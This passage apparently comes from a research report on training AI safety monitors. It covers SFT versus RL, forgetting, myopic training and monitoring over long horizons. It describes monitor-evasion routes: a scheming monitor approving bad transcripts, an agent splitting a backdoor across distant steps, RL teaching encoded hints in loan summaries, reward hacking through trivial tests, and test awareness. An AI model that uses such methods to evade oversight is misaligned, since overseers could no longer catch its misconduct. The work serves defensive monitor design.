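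Another option is to have a different model explain the flagged transcripts, so that the monitor never needs to produce prose. Na suggests adding explanations only when someone asks for an audit. The other model's explanation won't show how the monitor reached its verdict, but the reviewer mainly needs to know whether the agent misbehaved.

A developer could even choose an encoder, a model that scores text but can't generate it. Na's best guard was an encoder with 395 million parameters. It reached an F1 of 82.90, slightly above a reasoning guard with about three times as many parameters. At a 1% FPR, its recall was 44.8%, against 10.1% for the reasoning guard, although the two differ in design as well as output format. Na trained the encoder on inputs of at most 1,024 tokens, and many agent transcripts are far longer, so it is unclear whether an encoder would do as well at monitoring agents.

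### Training on verdicts and reasoning only in use

Training a monitor on verdicts alone is attractive even when the developer wants it to write out its reasoning in use. Martin and Roger found that this training improved written reasoning about as much as a simple form of RL on written reasoning did.

The main safety advantage of training on verdicts alone is that the monitor has no example traces to imitate. Olmo 3, by contrast, picked up remarks about being tested from DeepSeek-R1's answers. Training on verdicts may also avoid some of the overconfidence that Chegini and colleagues found, if that overconfidence comes from training on traces that always end in the right label. To check, a developer could train one copy of a monitor on verdicts and another on traces, then compare their recall at a 1% false positive rate when both reason before giving a verdict.

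This approach doesn't make the traces safe to rely on, so a developer should compare traces from before and after training, even though no training signal applied to them directly.

A scheming monitor would do its damage by approving transcripts it should have flagged. If the system reasons only about flagged transcripts, the monitor could give the storage-bucket transcript a low score and leave no reasoning to examine. A developer can partly close this gap by also sending a random sample of approved transcripts to the reasoning stage. But if 10 of 10,000 transcripts are bad, a 1% sample would usually contain none of them, so it makes sense to add transcripts with known misbehaviour and check whether the monitor approves those too.

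## Supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning

The choice between SFT and RL matters little when a monitor returns only a verdict, because both push it in the same direction. They can teach it quite different things if it also writes out its reasoning.

### The two objectives

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the losses that the two methods minimise in matching form:

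SFT loss = −average of log π(y | x), with y taken from a fixed dataset

RL loss = −average of A(x, y) × log π(y | x), with y sampled from the model

Here x is the transcript, y is an output, and π(y | x) is the probability the monitor assigns to y given x. The advantage A(x, y) measures how much better y scored than other outputs for the same transcript.

The dataset for SFT usually comes from a person or another model. RL can make a bad output less likely because the advantage can be negative, whereas SFT only makes the outputs in its dataset more likely.

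### Why the choice matters little for a bare verdict

Suppose the monitor can answer only "1" or "0", and let p be the probability it gives to the right label. The monitor computes p from a raw score for each label, called a logit. SFT minimises −log p, which pushes the right label's logit up in proportion to 1 − p. RL with a reward of 1 for the right label and 0 for the wrong one maximises the average reward, which is p, and pushes the same logit up in proportion to p(1 − p).

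| Probability of the right label (p) | SFT's push (1 − p) | RL's push (p(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

For a one-token verdict, the RL gradient is the SFT gradient multiplied by p, the probability the monitor assigns to the correct verdict. This holds for every weight in the network, because the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar relation for a simplified classifier.

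RL on one-token verdicts is mostly a slower, noisier version of SFT. When the monitor gives the correct verdict a probability of p = 0.1, SFT corrects it ten times as strongly as RL does. At p = 0.9 the two corrections are almost equal. RL also has to estimate its correction from samples. If the monitor gives eight verdicts at p = 0.1, there is a 43% chance that all eight are wrong, and RL then learns nothing from that transcript.

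RL does have an advantage when some labels are wrong. Suppose the storage-bucket transcript is mislabelled harmless, and the monitor rightly gives that label a probability of only 1%. SFT pushes the monitor towards the mistake with a strength of 0.99, and RL with a strength of about 0.01. But RL responds just as weakly to a correctly labelled transcript when the monitor gives the correct label the same low probability, and the monitor most needs to learn from those transcripts.

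When the verdict is a single token, SFT also teaches the monitor little besides the answer. Liang and colleagues point out that "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct answers to 2 + 2, and that SFT teaches a model its teacher's preference among them along with the answer. In their simplified classifier, learning this preference is enough to cause errors on a task the model had already mastered, even though every training example is correct. RL that rewards any correct wording does not cause these errors. If "1" is the only permitted way to report misbehaviour, there is no such preference to learn, whereas a reasoning trace can reach the same verdict in many ways.

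### One group of eight rollouts

SFT on written reasoning trains the monitor to reproduce an example trace token by token. If the trace has 300 tokens and the verdict has one, 300 of the 301 tokens the monitor is trained to predict are reasoning, so it is also trained to imitate the trace's style and any asides.

RL compares whole rollouts with their group's average. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also divides the difference by the spread of the group's rewards. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes*, give the formula for the advantage of rollout i, where r is its reward:

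A(i) = (r(i) − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the monitor judges the storage-bucket transcript eight times and is right six times. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.433, or about +0.58, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.75) / 0.433, or about −1.73. Training pushes each wrong rollout down three times as hard as it pushes each correct one up, and the eight advantages add up to zero.

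Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, whether or not it contributed to the verdict. Suppose the monitor remarks in some rollouts that the administrator role looks planted. If the remark appears in three of the six correct rollouts and one of the two wrong ones, the advantages cancel (3 × 0.58 − 1.73 ≈ 0). If it appears in three correct rollouts and no wrong ones, they sum to about +1.73 and the remark becomes more common. An outcome reward therefore tends to teach a monitor to write about tests when such remarks correlate with correct verdicts, as they might if the bad transcripts look staged.

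The version of GRPO that Hou and colleagues describe divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so each token in a wrong 600-token trace is penalized half as much as each token in a wrong 300-token trace. This could let long, mistaken reasoning persist.

### Does RL make a better monitor?

Martin and Roger compared one-token SFT with RL on written reasoning, using the same agent transcripts for both. When both monitors reasoned before answering, they were about equally accurate, although only the RL monitor had reasoned during training. The most accurate monitor was trained with one-token SFT and then RL. Throughout RL, its reward was higher than that of a monitor trained with RL alone.

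This result is stronger evidence that one-token SFT works well than that RL is limited, because Martin and Roger tuned their RL only lightly. They do not suggest that one-token SFT can replace RL. But the SFT monitor reached this accuracy without any reward acting on its prose. It also took much less compute to train, since each RL step required 1,024 written rollouts (eight for each of 128 transcripts) and SFT required none. A developer could reasonably start with one-token SFT and add RL only if the monitor misses its accuracy target.

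Developers more often prepare a monitor for RL by first training it on written examples. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) describes a monitor that intervenes in conversations. The researchers first used SFT to teach it the possible interventions and the required output format, sampling the examples at random so that rare interventions would appear often enough. Martin and Roger's SFT examples contained no reasoning to imitate, so their result shows that examples of reasoning are not essential.

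Diwan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the fullest test of the usual order in *CoT-Guard*. They trained Qwen3-4B to read a coding request, an agent's reasoning and its code, and decide whether the agent had pursued a hidden objective. Before this training, the model often noticed the extra behaviour but mistook it for part of the user's request. In the storage-bucket case, a monitor with this weakness might mention the administrator role but assume the user had asked for it.

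For the SFT stage, Diwan and colleagues collected traces from Qwen3-32B on cases that it judged reliably but that were difficult for the small model. The 11,136 training samples covered three fairly obvious side tasks: deleting a file, downloading something from a website and sending a file elsewhere. The RL stage used GRPO with eight rollouts for each of 5,690 samples. Its side tasks were subtler, such as making the code run five times slower or adding a debugging option that hides errors.

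The finished monitor averaged 75.7% on nine other side tasks, compared with 54.1% for Qwen3-32B (its teacher), 56.5% for GPT-5.4 and 83.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The score is the share of bad cases flagged multiplied by the share of harmless cases left alone. The monitor's results varied widely by task. It scored 94.9% on unrequested changes to file permissions, which resemble the storage-bucket case, but only 0.9% on code that misbehaves in a rare edge case.

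The score also doesn't show how well the monitor would perform at a strict threshold. A monitor that scores 75.7% could catch 76% of bad cases with almost no false alarms, or it could catch 87% and wrongly flag 13% of harmless cases, which is far too many for most uses.

### How much of the gain comes from RL itself

The CoT-Guard model averaged 33.7% with SFT alone and 66.9% with RL alone. The two stages used different side tasks, so the gap may not be due to the training method alone. Diwan and colleagues also ran RL on the obvious side tasks, which allows a fairer comparison.

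| SFT side tasks | RL side tasks | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 13.4% |
| Obvious | None | 33.7% |
| None | Obvious | 40.8% |
| Obvious | Obvious | 54.8% |
| None | Subtle | 66.9% |
| Obvious | Subtle | 75.7% |

With training on the same obvious side tasks, RL beat SFT by about 7 points. Training with RL on the subtle side tasks instead added another 26 points, so most of RL's apparent advantage came from harder training cases. Adding SFT before RL raised performance by 14 points with the obvious side tasks and 9 with the subtle ones.

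The table has no row for SFT on the subtle side tasks, where good training traces would have been hard to get. Qwen3-32B scored only 20.7% on one of these tasks and 30.0% on another, so it could have supplied few good traces to copy. RL needs correct labels but not correct traces, so a developer can use it when no available model can demonstrate the reasoning. One-token SFT has the same advantage, but Diwan and colleagues did not compare it.

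### A reward that depends on the trace

Diwan and colleagues rewarded the trace as well as the verdict on bad cases. A rollout received 1 if it flagged the case and its trace correctly identified the evidence, 0.5 if the trace noticed the hidden objective but the verdict did not flag it, and 0 otherwise. On a harmless case, a rollout received 1 for not flagging and 0 for flagging.

For the storage-bucket transcript, the monitor earns the full reward only if it names the administrator role. It earns nothing for a lucky guess or for a correct verdict reached without writing down the evidence. Withholding the reward in the second case should discourage the monitor from moving that part of its reasoning out of the trace. Rewarding named evidence conflicts little with rewarding the verdict, but it still directly trains what the monitor writes, and it does not constrain what else the trace contains.

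The half reward makes the monitor less likely to flag transcripts. Suppose the monitor assigns probability q to a transcript being bad and has named the right evidence in its trace. Flagging the transcript earns q on average. Not flagging it earns 1 − q from the chance that the transcript is harmless, plus 0.5q from the half reward. Flagging therefore earns a higher average reward only when q is above 2/3, whereas the cut-off would be 1/2 if only correct verdicts were rewarded. The half reward also encourages the monitor to mention a suspicion in every trace, since doing so never lowers the reward.

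A developer could partly correct the reluctance by resetting the threshold. The published comparisons don't show whether grading the traces improved accuracy, because they vary the training stages and the data but keep the reward the same. Training another copy with a reward for the verdict alone would answer this question.

### RL disturbs a model less

Fine-tuning on a new task often makes a model worse at old ones, an effect known as forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or software tool use. They tested each copy on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, instruction following and programming. RL improved the new skill while hardly changing the benchmark scores, whereas SFT lowered those scores much more for similar gains in the new skill.

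Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in four Llama and Qwen models with up to eight billion parameters. The table shows their results for Qwen 2.5 7B. The SFT examples came from a larger Llama model. The losses are averages over tasks that the Qwen model did not train on.

| Training task | SFT gain (points) | SFT loss elsewhere | RL gain (points) | RL loss elsewhere |
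|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far each method moves the model's outputs. They measure this with the KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the trained model π:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y | x) × log(π₀(y | x) / π(y | x))

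The sum runs over possible outputs y, and the researchers average the result over inputs x from the new task. If training raises the monitor's probability of "1" for the storage-bucket transcript from 0.30 to 0.90, the KL divergence is 0.30 × log(0.30 / 0.90) + 0.70 × log(0.70 / 0.10), or about 1.03 with natural logarithms. If training leaves the probabilities unchanged, the divergence is zero.

In a small image-recognition experiment, the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method had trained the model. For the language models, it accounted for 71%. SFT could match or beat RL at limiting forgetting when its examples stayed close to the original model's behaviour. In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out the set of correct labels that required the smallest KL divergence, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL did. SFT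 on the outputs of an RL-trained model caused about as much forgetting as RL.

Forgetting therefore seems to depend on where the training outputs come from. RL strengthens outputs that the model already produces fairly often, while SFT can pull the model towards text it would rarely have written. Negative advantages do not seem to explain why RL causes less forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting stayed low when they removed negative advantages from RL, and stayed high when they added negative examples to training on a fixed dataset. Chen and colleagues likewise found that SFT caused little or no forgetting if the model generated fresh examples at the start of each pass through the data, but that using examples from the original model alone was not enough to achieve this.

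A developer could use this method for a monitor that needs to practise written reasoning. Before each pass, the monitor would write new traces, and the developer would keep those with correct verdicts. This should reduce forgetting, but selecting traces by their verdicts puts the same indirect pressure on the prose as RL does.

The KL divergence predicts forgetting less reliably than those percentages suggest. Chen and colleagues found that the link did not always hold in their experiments. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that a larger divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less forgetting of instruction following on another. Each of these correlations used only six data points, so they are weak evidence. A developer can use the KL divergence as an easily computed early warning but still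 has to test the abilities directly.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves, for a simple mixture of old and new behaviour, that SFT on new data alone eventually removes the old behaviour, while a form of RL barely disturbs it. However, the RL target explicitly includes the old behaviour, so the proof partly assumes the advantage it is meant to explain.

Most of this difference should disappear for one-token monitors. Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation applies only when many outputs are equally good, so that RL can settle on those nearest the original model. A verdict has only one right answer, and two monitors that give that answer the same probability have moved equally far from the original model on that transcript. This fits Martin and Roger's finding that general-knowledge and instruction-following scores stayed flat after one-token SFT.

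### Less forgetting preserves awareness too

Low forgetting is useful if the original model did badly on situational awareness tests, because those results are more likely to still describe the monitor after training. But if the original model could already recognise when it was being tested, RL will probably leave that ability in place. None of these forgetting studies measured situational awareness, but there is no obvious reason why RL would preserve instruction following and programming but not situational awareness.

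Forgetting also measures only what a model loses, and a model can keep all its old skills while gaining new ones. Remarks about alignment tests, for example, became far more common during o3's RL. A small KL divergence doesn't rule out such gains either, because it is averaged over the training task. A monitor's training task consists of ordinary transcripts, so a change that appears only when a transcript looks like a test would hardly affect the average.

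A developer can't rely on SFT's forgetting to remove unwanted awareness, because SFT gives the developer no control over which abilities the model loses. The lost abilities may also be easy to recover. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which forgotten abilities returned after a little retraining, and other work in which a well-chosen prompt restored them.

Loss of knowledge alone can't explain some of the lowest scores after SFT. Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematical traces from a larger model, and it then scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro. Most questions on that test have ten options, so random guessing would score about 10%. The model probably didn't give its answers in a form that the scoring program accepted. A multiple-choice awareness test could fail in the same way and make a monitor look safer than it is.

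Later training can also restore what SFT has suppressed. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that reasoning on unfamiliar tasks first improved during SFT and then declined, and that RL afterwards mainly recovered the lost ability. Many developers train monitors in the same order, so those who find low awareness after SFT would need to measure it again after RL.

Shlegeris's quiz suggests a stricter test, in which the developer briefly trains the finished monitor on some of the awareness questions and tests it on the rest, then does the same with the original model. If a few hundred examples bring the monitor back to the original model's level, SFT probably hid the ability rather than removing it. If the monitor stays well below that level, the developer has better evidence of a real loss, though another kind of training might still restore the ability.

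### Whether gains reach untrained skills

Developers want a monitor to catch kinds of misbehaviour that were not in its training data, but the more widely a training method's gains spread, the more likely it is to improve situational awareness too. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces the popular claim that "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" to experiments in which SFT made models steadily worse at unfamiliar versions of their tasks. Later studies support part of the claim.

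Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions. They trained one with SFT on correct traces from Qwen3-32B and the other with RL that rewarded correct answers. Each figure below is the average of four benchmarks. The paper gives the RL copy's average on other reasoning benchmarks as 60.0%, but the four scores average 51.0%.

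| Type of task | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Tasks with little reasoning | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

Both methods improved reasoning outside mathematics, so the claim that SFT only memorises is too strong. The large difference between them is in the last row, which includes conversation and instruction following. Some of the SFT copy's losses there may again be formatting failures, since it scored only 2.3% on a test of spotting false statements. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found that RL on mathematics left a more even mix of skills than SFT did, but it describes the gains outside mathematics as limited.

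Hou and colleagues argue that such comparisons give SFT too little data. RL typically trains on eight rollouts per question, while SFT trains on one correct answer. SFT transferred about as well as RL when they gave it as many rollouts as RL had used, about 138,000 including wrong ones. SFT on a mixture of 90% examples from an RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B did even better than RL. That mixture requires running RL first, so the result doesn't show that SFT could have done as well from the start. But it supports Shenfeld and colleagues' view that the source of the examples matters more than the algorithm.

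The extra examples also covered more ways of solving each problem, including rare ones, and Hou and colleagues think this explains the better transfer. Training a monitor on many different traces per transcript should therefore have wider effects than training it on one. This could help the monitor recognise new forms of sabotage, but it is also a reason to test more of the monitor's abilities after training.

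How much a model's fine-tuning transfers to other tasks also depends on its size. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on identical mathematical traces and found that weaker ones copied the length of the reasoning without learning much that transferred. This is mildly reassuring for very small monitors, but less so for those with around eight billion parameters. On a graduate-level science test, Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 39.7% to 48.5%, and the 14-billion-parameter version from 44.1% to 63.3%. Even traces from a simple arithmetic game improved the larger model's performance in science and programming, which suggests it had learned general habits such as checking its work and backtracking.

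After training on reasoning traces, the models refused fewer harmful requests, and they sometimes justified complying by assuming that a request was educational. Refusals fell much less when Ren and colleagues removed the reasoning from the same examples. A monitor might similarly learn to find innocent explanations for an administrator role, although no one has tested this.

These studies trained models that had not yet been trained as assistants, and mostly used long mathematical traces. Monitor training usually starts from an assistant and covers a narrower task, so its effects may be smaller, but they may follow a similar pattern over time. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, several untrained skills got worse early in SFT but ended above their starting level after eight passes through the data. A developer who tested a monitor's awareness only after the first pass might record a fall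 that later training would reverse.

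## Training on short episodes

The RL described so far rewards a monitor for one answer about one transcript. A developer could instead train a monitor to investigate, opening files and searching logs over dozens of steps before giving a verdict. Shorter episodes should give a model less practice at planning, which is a reason to prefer them for a trusted monitor. The relevant length is the number of successive decisions the model makes for each reward, rather than the length of the transcript or the output.

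### What has to be short

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) counts a step as ending when the model receives a reward or a response from its environment. By that count, a monitor that reads 200,000 tokens and answers with one token takes a single step, even if it writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning first. Each tool call ends a step, because the tool returns a result that can change what the model does next.

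| Monitor | Input | Output | Steps per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels a whole transcript | Long | One token | 1 |
| Reasons about a whole transcript, then scores it | Long | Long | 1 |
| Labels one piece of a transcript | Short | One token | 1 |
| Investigates with tools | Many short extracts | Many calls and a verdict | Dozens |

Cutting transcripts into pieces therefore does nothing to shorten the horizon of a monitor that already gives one verdict per transcript.

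### What each kind of episode rewards

Rewarding a monitor for one verdict teaches it which patterns in a transcript go with which label. A monitor that investigates also has to choose what to read. The auditor in *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), for example, uses tools that return at most two transcripts at a time and cut each block of reasoning or tool use to 600 characters, so it has to decide which blocks are worth another call. Training such a monitor with RL, even with a reward only for the final verdict, would favour good choices about where to look, what to remember and when to stop.

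*Long-MDR* (2026) trains search agents this way and raises the limit on tool calls as they improve, because longer episodes call for "deeper search, repeated verification, and hypothesis revision". A good investigator needs these skills, but a model carrying out a hidden plan would need them too. An investigator also benefits from learning about its surroundings, such as what the logs record and how many calls it has left. This knowledge is closer to situational awareness than anything rewarded when a monitor gives only a single verdict.

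### Why one decision gives no credit for planning

In ordinary RL, training favours the action at step i that maximises the current reward plus the expected later ones:

r(i) + γ × r(i+1) + γ² × r(i+2) + …

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Myopic training sets γ to zero, which leaves only r(i).

Suppose a monitor writes a note about a transcript, is rewarded for the note's accuracy, and then gives a verdict after reading only the note. A plain note gets a reward of 1.0 and leads to a verdict that gets 0.7 on average. A slightly distorted note that contains a hidden hint gets 0.9 and leads to a verdict that gets 1.0. With no discounting (γ = 1), the totals are 1.7 and 1.9, so ordinary RL teaches the monitor to include the hint. Myopic training reinforces the note using only the note's own reward, which is 1.0 without the hint and 0.9 with it, so the monitor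 learns to write the plain note.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. Ordinary RL gives a model an incentive to control every later state and reward that its action can affect, while their method limits that incentive to the current state and reward. A monitor that gives one verdict and stops has no later reward, so ordinary RL is already myopic for it.

Long episodes make planning worth learning, but they don't guarantee that a model learns to plan. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) points out that one final reward spread over many decisions doesn't reveal which of them mattered. This can make planning hard to learn from long episodes.

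### The MONA experiments

MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) trains the model on only the reward for the current step, but that reward includes an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be later. The overseer judges the step without seeing its outcome. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three settings, using the same rewards for both.

In the setting most relevant to encoding ability, Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant after reading only the rewritten text. Another model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

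With ordinary RL, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it almost never triggered the penalty, because it had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. One Welsh applicant, whom it should have accepted, had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, and the model wrote that this was a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an otherwise identical English applicant, whom it should have rejected, it wrote that the same figures left very little disposable income. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without nationality, and changing the nationality in an application didn't affect its performance.

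In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and ordinary RL still produced the hidden version. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality. A developer who never penalises anything in a monitor's text could therefore still end up with encoded text if the horizon lets encoding increase the reward.

In the second setting, the model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned reward if it passed those tests. A grader checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary RL, the model learned to write trivial tests, and its programs did badly on a separate, thorough set of tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training but wrote better programs.

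The third setting, a small grid world, allowed longer horizons. A simple agent had to push one box into a hole, but by blocking a camera it could push in two boxes and score twice. Cheating became more common as the horizon grew. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reports from the released data that a neural network trained with ordinary RL cheated 91.5% of the time, compared with 0.0% for MONA. When Heath replaced the ideal overseer with one learned from examples, the best run never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the ideal overseer. Too little training may explain the low rate, since that run had 1,536 training steps and the original had about a million.

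Most of the differences between these settings and monitoring favour the monitor. A monitor that gives one verdict can't shape the conditions for a later output, as the model did in both language-model settings. It also has a correct label to learn from and needs no overseer to look ahead. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that simple myopic training might leave agents unable to plan over long periods, but this would matter little for a monitor that only reads and labels.

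### Planning that a short horizon leaves alone

Farquhar and colleagues say their method removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee anything about what the model does. A model that could plan before monitor training can still plan afterwards. They compare this with language models that write coherent paragraphs even though they were trained to predict one token at a time.

Training on short episodes may also improve long plans indirectly. *h1* (2025), a study of training on longer chains of reasoning, analyses a simplified model that assumes training on short chains can't improve the skills specific to long ones. This assumption may not hold in a real network, which uses the same weights for both. Even in the simplified model, training on short chains makes each step more reliable. If a plan depends on ten independent steps all succeeding, raising each step's success rate from 90% to 95%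 raises the whole plan's success rate from 35% to 60%.

A more serious gap is that a horizon of one gives no protection against encoding inside a monitor's written reasoning. MONA prevented encoding in the loan setting because the summary and the decision were separate steps, so the reward for the decision did not affect the summary. A monitor's reasoning trace and its verdict form one step, so the reward for the verdict also shapes the trace, much as ordinary RL shaped the loan summaries. Encoding would usually help a monitor less, because there is no forbidden fact that would improve its verdicts. A developer who still wants protection against it has to train on verdicts alone.

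No published study appears to measure how situational awareness changes with episode length. The MONA experiments measured cheating and encoding, and their language-model episodes had only two steps. The closest evidence is the remark by one of o3's researchers that metagaming was rare on single-turn questions. That remark describes where the behaviour appeared, so it doesn't show what training on shorter episodes would have produced. A direct test would train copies of one monitor on the same cases, with some copies giving a single verdict and others investigating with up to 10 or 40 tool calls. It would then compare the copies' situational awareness at equal accuracy.

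### Harm that no single piece contains

Developers also have reasons to shorten what the monitor reads. A long transcript may not fit in a small model's context, and some monitors perform poorly even when it does. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) varied sessions from 2 to 64 turns and found that two of seven monitors were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, a drop that nothing in their short-session results predicted.

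Cutting a transcript into pieces creates a different weakness. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a decomposition attack as a harmful goal split into requests that achieve it only when combined. An agent can split its own misconduct across the pieces in the same way.

Suppose a user asks an agent to set up a deployment role and, later, to let an outside auditor read the logs. At step 12, the agent creates a role called ops-1 with administrator rights, which only the team can use. At step 480, it allows the auditor's account to use ops-1. Together, the two edits give an outsider full control. The first is what the user asked for, and the second also appears to be, unless the monitor has information about ops-1's rights.

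In a harmless transcript, the administrator role might be called ops-2, while ops-1 can only read logs. The two pieces look the same as before apart from a role name, which means nothing by itself. A monitor that reads the pieces separately might score them 0.15 and 0.20 in both transcripts. Any combination of those scores, such as the maximum or average, is then the same for the backdoor and the honest work. No threshold can separate the two transcripts, because splitting them removed the link between the pieces before the monitor scored anything.

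Pramod and colleagues found that, for all nine models they compared, monitors had a higher AUROC on split-up harm when they read the whole history than when they read one message at a time. The gains, from 0.033 to 0.089, are fairly small, perhaps because a single message often reveals the goal. In one of their transcripts, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and sends the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68, which looks bad even out of context. Reading one message at a time should reduce performance more in cases like the two role edits.

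Small models also perform poorly when given all the steps of a task. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on harmful tasks split into plausible steps. Each model flagged under 5% of cases from the first step. Llama-Guard-3-8B's detection rate rose from 4.1% to 27.0% as its input included more steps, so it still missed most cases. Because every task was harmful, part of that rise may come from the model flagging longer inputs more readily. The guards also read task descriptions rather than agent transcripts.

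### Carrying a summary forward

A monitor can read in pieces and still connect them if it keeps notes. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, use one small model, Qwen3-4B, both to update a security note and to judge the agent's next action:

note(t) = M(note(t−1), step(t−1))

verdict(t) = J(action(t), note(t))

In the example, the note after step 12 might read "ops-1: administrator rights, team only". With that note, the judge would see both halves of the backdoor at step 480. A note that read "created the deployment role as requested" would be true, but it wouldn't help the judge because it omits these details.

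Notes also save compute. If an agent takes 400 steps of 500 tokens each, a monitor that rereads the whole history at every step processes about 40 million tokens, compared with 600,000 if it reads only the latest step and a 1,000-token note.

Wang and colleagues' system cut the success rate from 100% to 8.3% for attacks that chain harmless-looking tool calls, while the agent scored 94.4% on harmless tasks. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) reports a smaller gain with GPT-4.1 mini. At a false positive rate of 1.47%, a monitor that kept a record of earlier activity caught 65.8% of misuse, compared with 55% for the best monitor without one.

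The note has to keep the right facts, which is hard when their importance only becomes clear later. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) had Claude models look for violations such as replacing a forbidden $9,500 payment with three payments of $3,100. In transcripts of over 50,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave violations and harmless cases nearly the same average suspicion score. When one stage extracted a neutral ledger of facts and another judged it, the gap grew to more than 1.5 points on a five-point scale for most kinds of violation. But the researchers wrote a separate extraction prompt for each kind, so the first stage was told what to look for. The weakest model gained little on the harder tasks, and the ledger's neutral wording sometimes hid the significance of the split payments.

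Ordinary software can supply some of the missing links between distant steps. *Back to Basics* (2026) connects distant steps that involve the same file or other object and gives the connections to the monitor as hints. A similar program could pair steps 12 and 480 because both change ops-1, without any training that might make the monitor more capable.

Training a model to write the notes can lengthen the horizon again. Wang and colleagues train the note-writer and the judge together with RL, and describe the memory as optimised to keep early signals that matter only later. If training rewards a note for a verdict made 400 steps later, the note-writer has the same incentive to encode information as the model that wrote coded loan summaries. Freezing the judge doesn't remove this incentive. When Farquhar and colleagues scored each loan summary by the decision a frozen model made from it, the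 encoding came back even though training was myopic.

A safer reward would depend only on the note, not on the later verdict. For example, a program could check whether the note lists every permission change. But the monitor would then learn to record only the kinds of fact its developer had thought to check. A developer can avoid this trade-off by training the monitor to give one verdict on the whole transcript, if the transcript fits in its context and tests show that it can handle the length.

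## Limiting how far training moves the model

Output format, learning signal and episode length determine what a monitor practises during training. A developer can also limit how far training moves the monitor from the original model. They can cap the number of training steps, penalise KL divergence from the original model, train only a small LoRA adapter, or freeze the model and train a probe on it. These options run roughly from loosest to strictest, though a heavy KL penalty can keep a model closer to the original than a small adapter does.

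### What one training step contains

A cap on steps limits how many times training updates the weights, but not how large each update is or how much text goes into it. With Martin and Roger's settings, one RL step uses 1,024 rollouts. If a rollout averages 500 tokens, the step adjusts the probabilities of 512,000 tokens. One step of their single-token SFT uses 64 examples and adjusts the probabilities of 64 tokens, 1/8,000 as many. A full pass through 42,000 cyberattack conversations takes about 656 SFT steps and still adjusts the probabilities of less than a tenth as many tokens as one RL step.

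Counting tokens overstates how much more an RL step can teach than an SFT step. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) argues that a rollout gives the model only about one bit of information about the task, because only the reward depends on the right answer. By that estimate, the RL step supplies at most 1,024 bits and the SFT step at most 64, a ratio of 16. Both counts matter for a monitor, because the bits limit what a step can teach it about judging transcripts and the tokens show how much of its own prose the step can alter in the process.

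A cap on verdict examples can also leave most of the training uncapped. Martin and Roger's monitor tended to answer its old question about harm, and they largely fixed this by adding general instruction-following data. In one experiment they used 200,000 such samples, averaging 4,000 tokens, alongside 3,000 one-token verdicts. When they shuffled the two together, the verdicts made up so little of the average error that much of their effect disappeared. Training on the verdicts first worked better. At 64 examples a step, that first stage lasts about 47 steps, and a cap on it would not cover the 800 million tokens that follow. Martin and Roger did limit the second stage in another way, by having the same Qwen3 model write the sample answers so that the training wouldn't teach it a new style.

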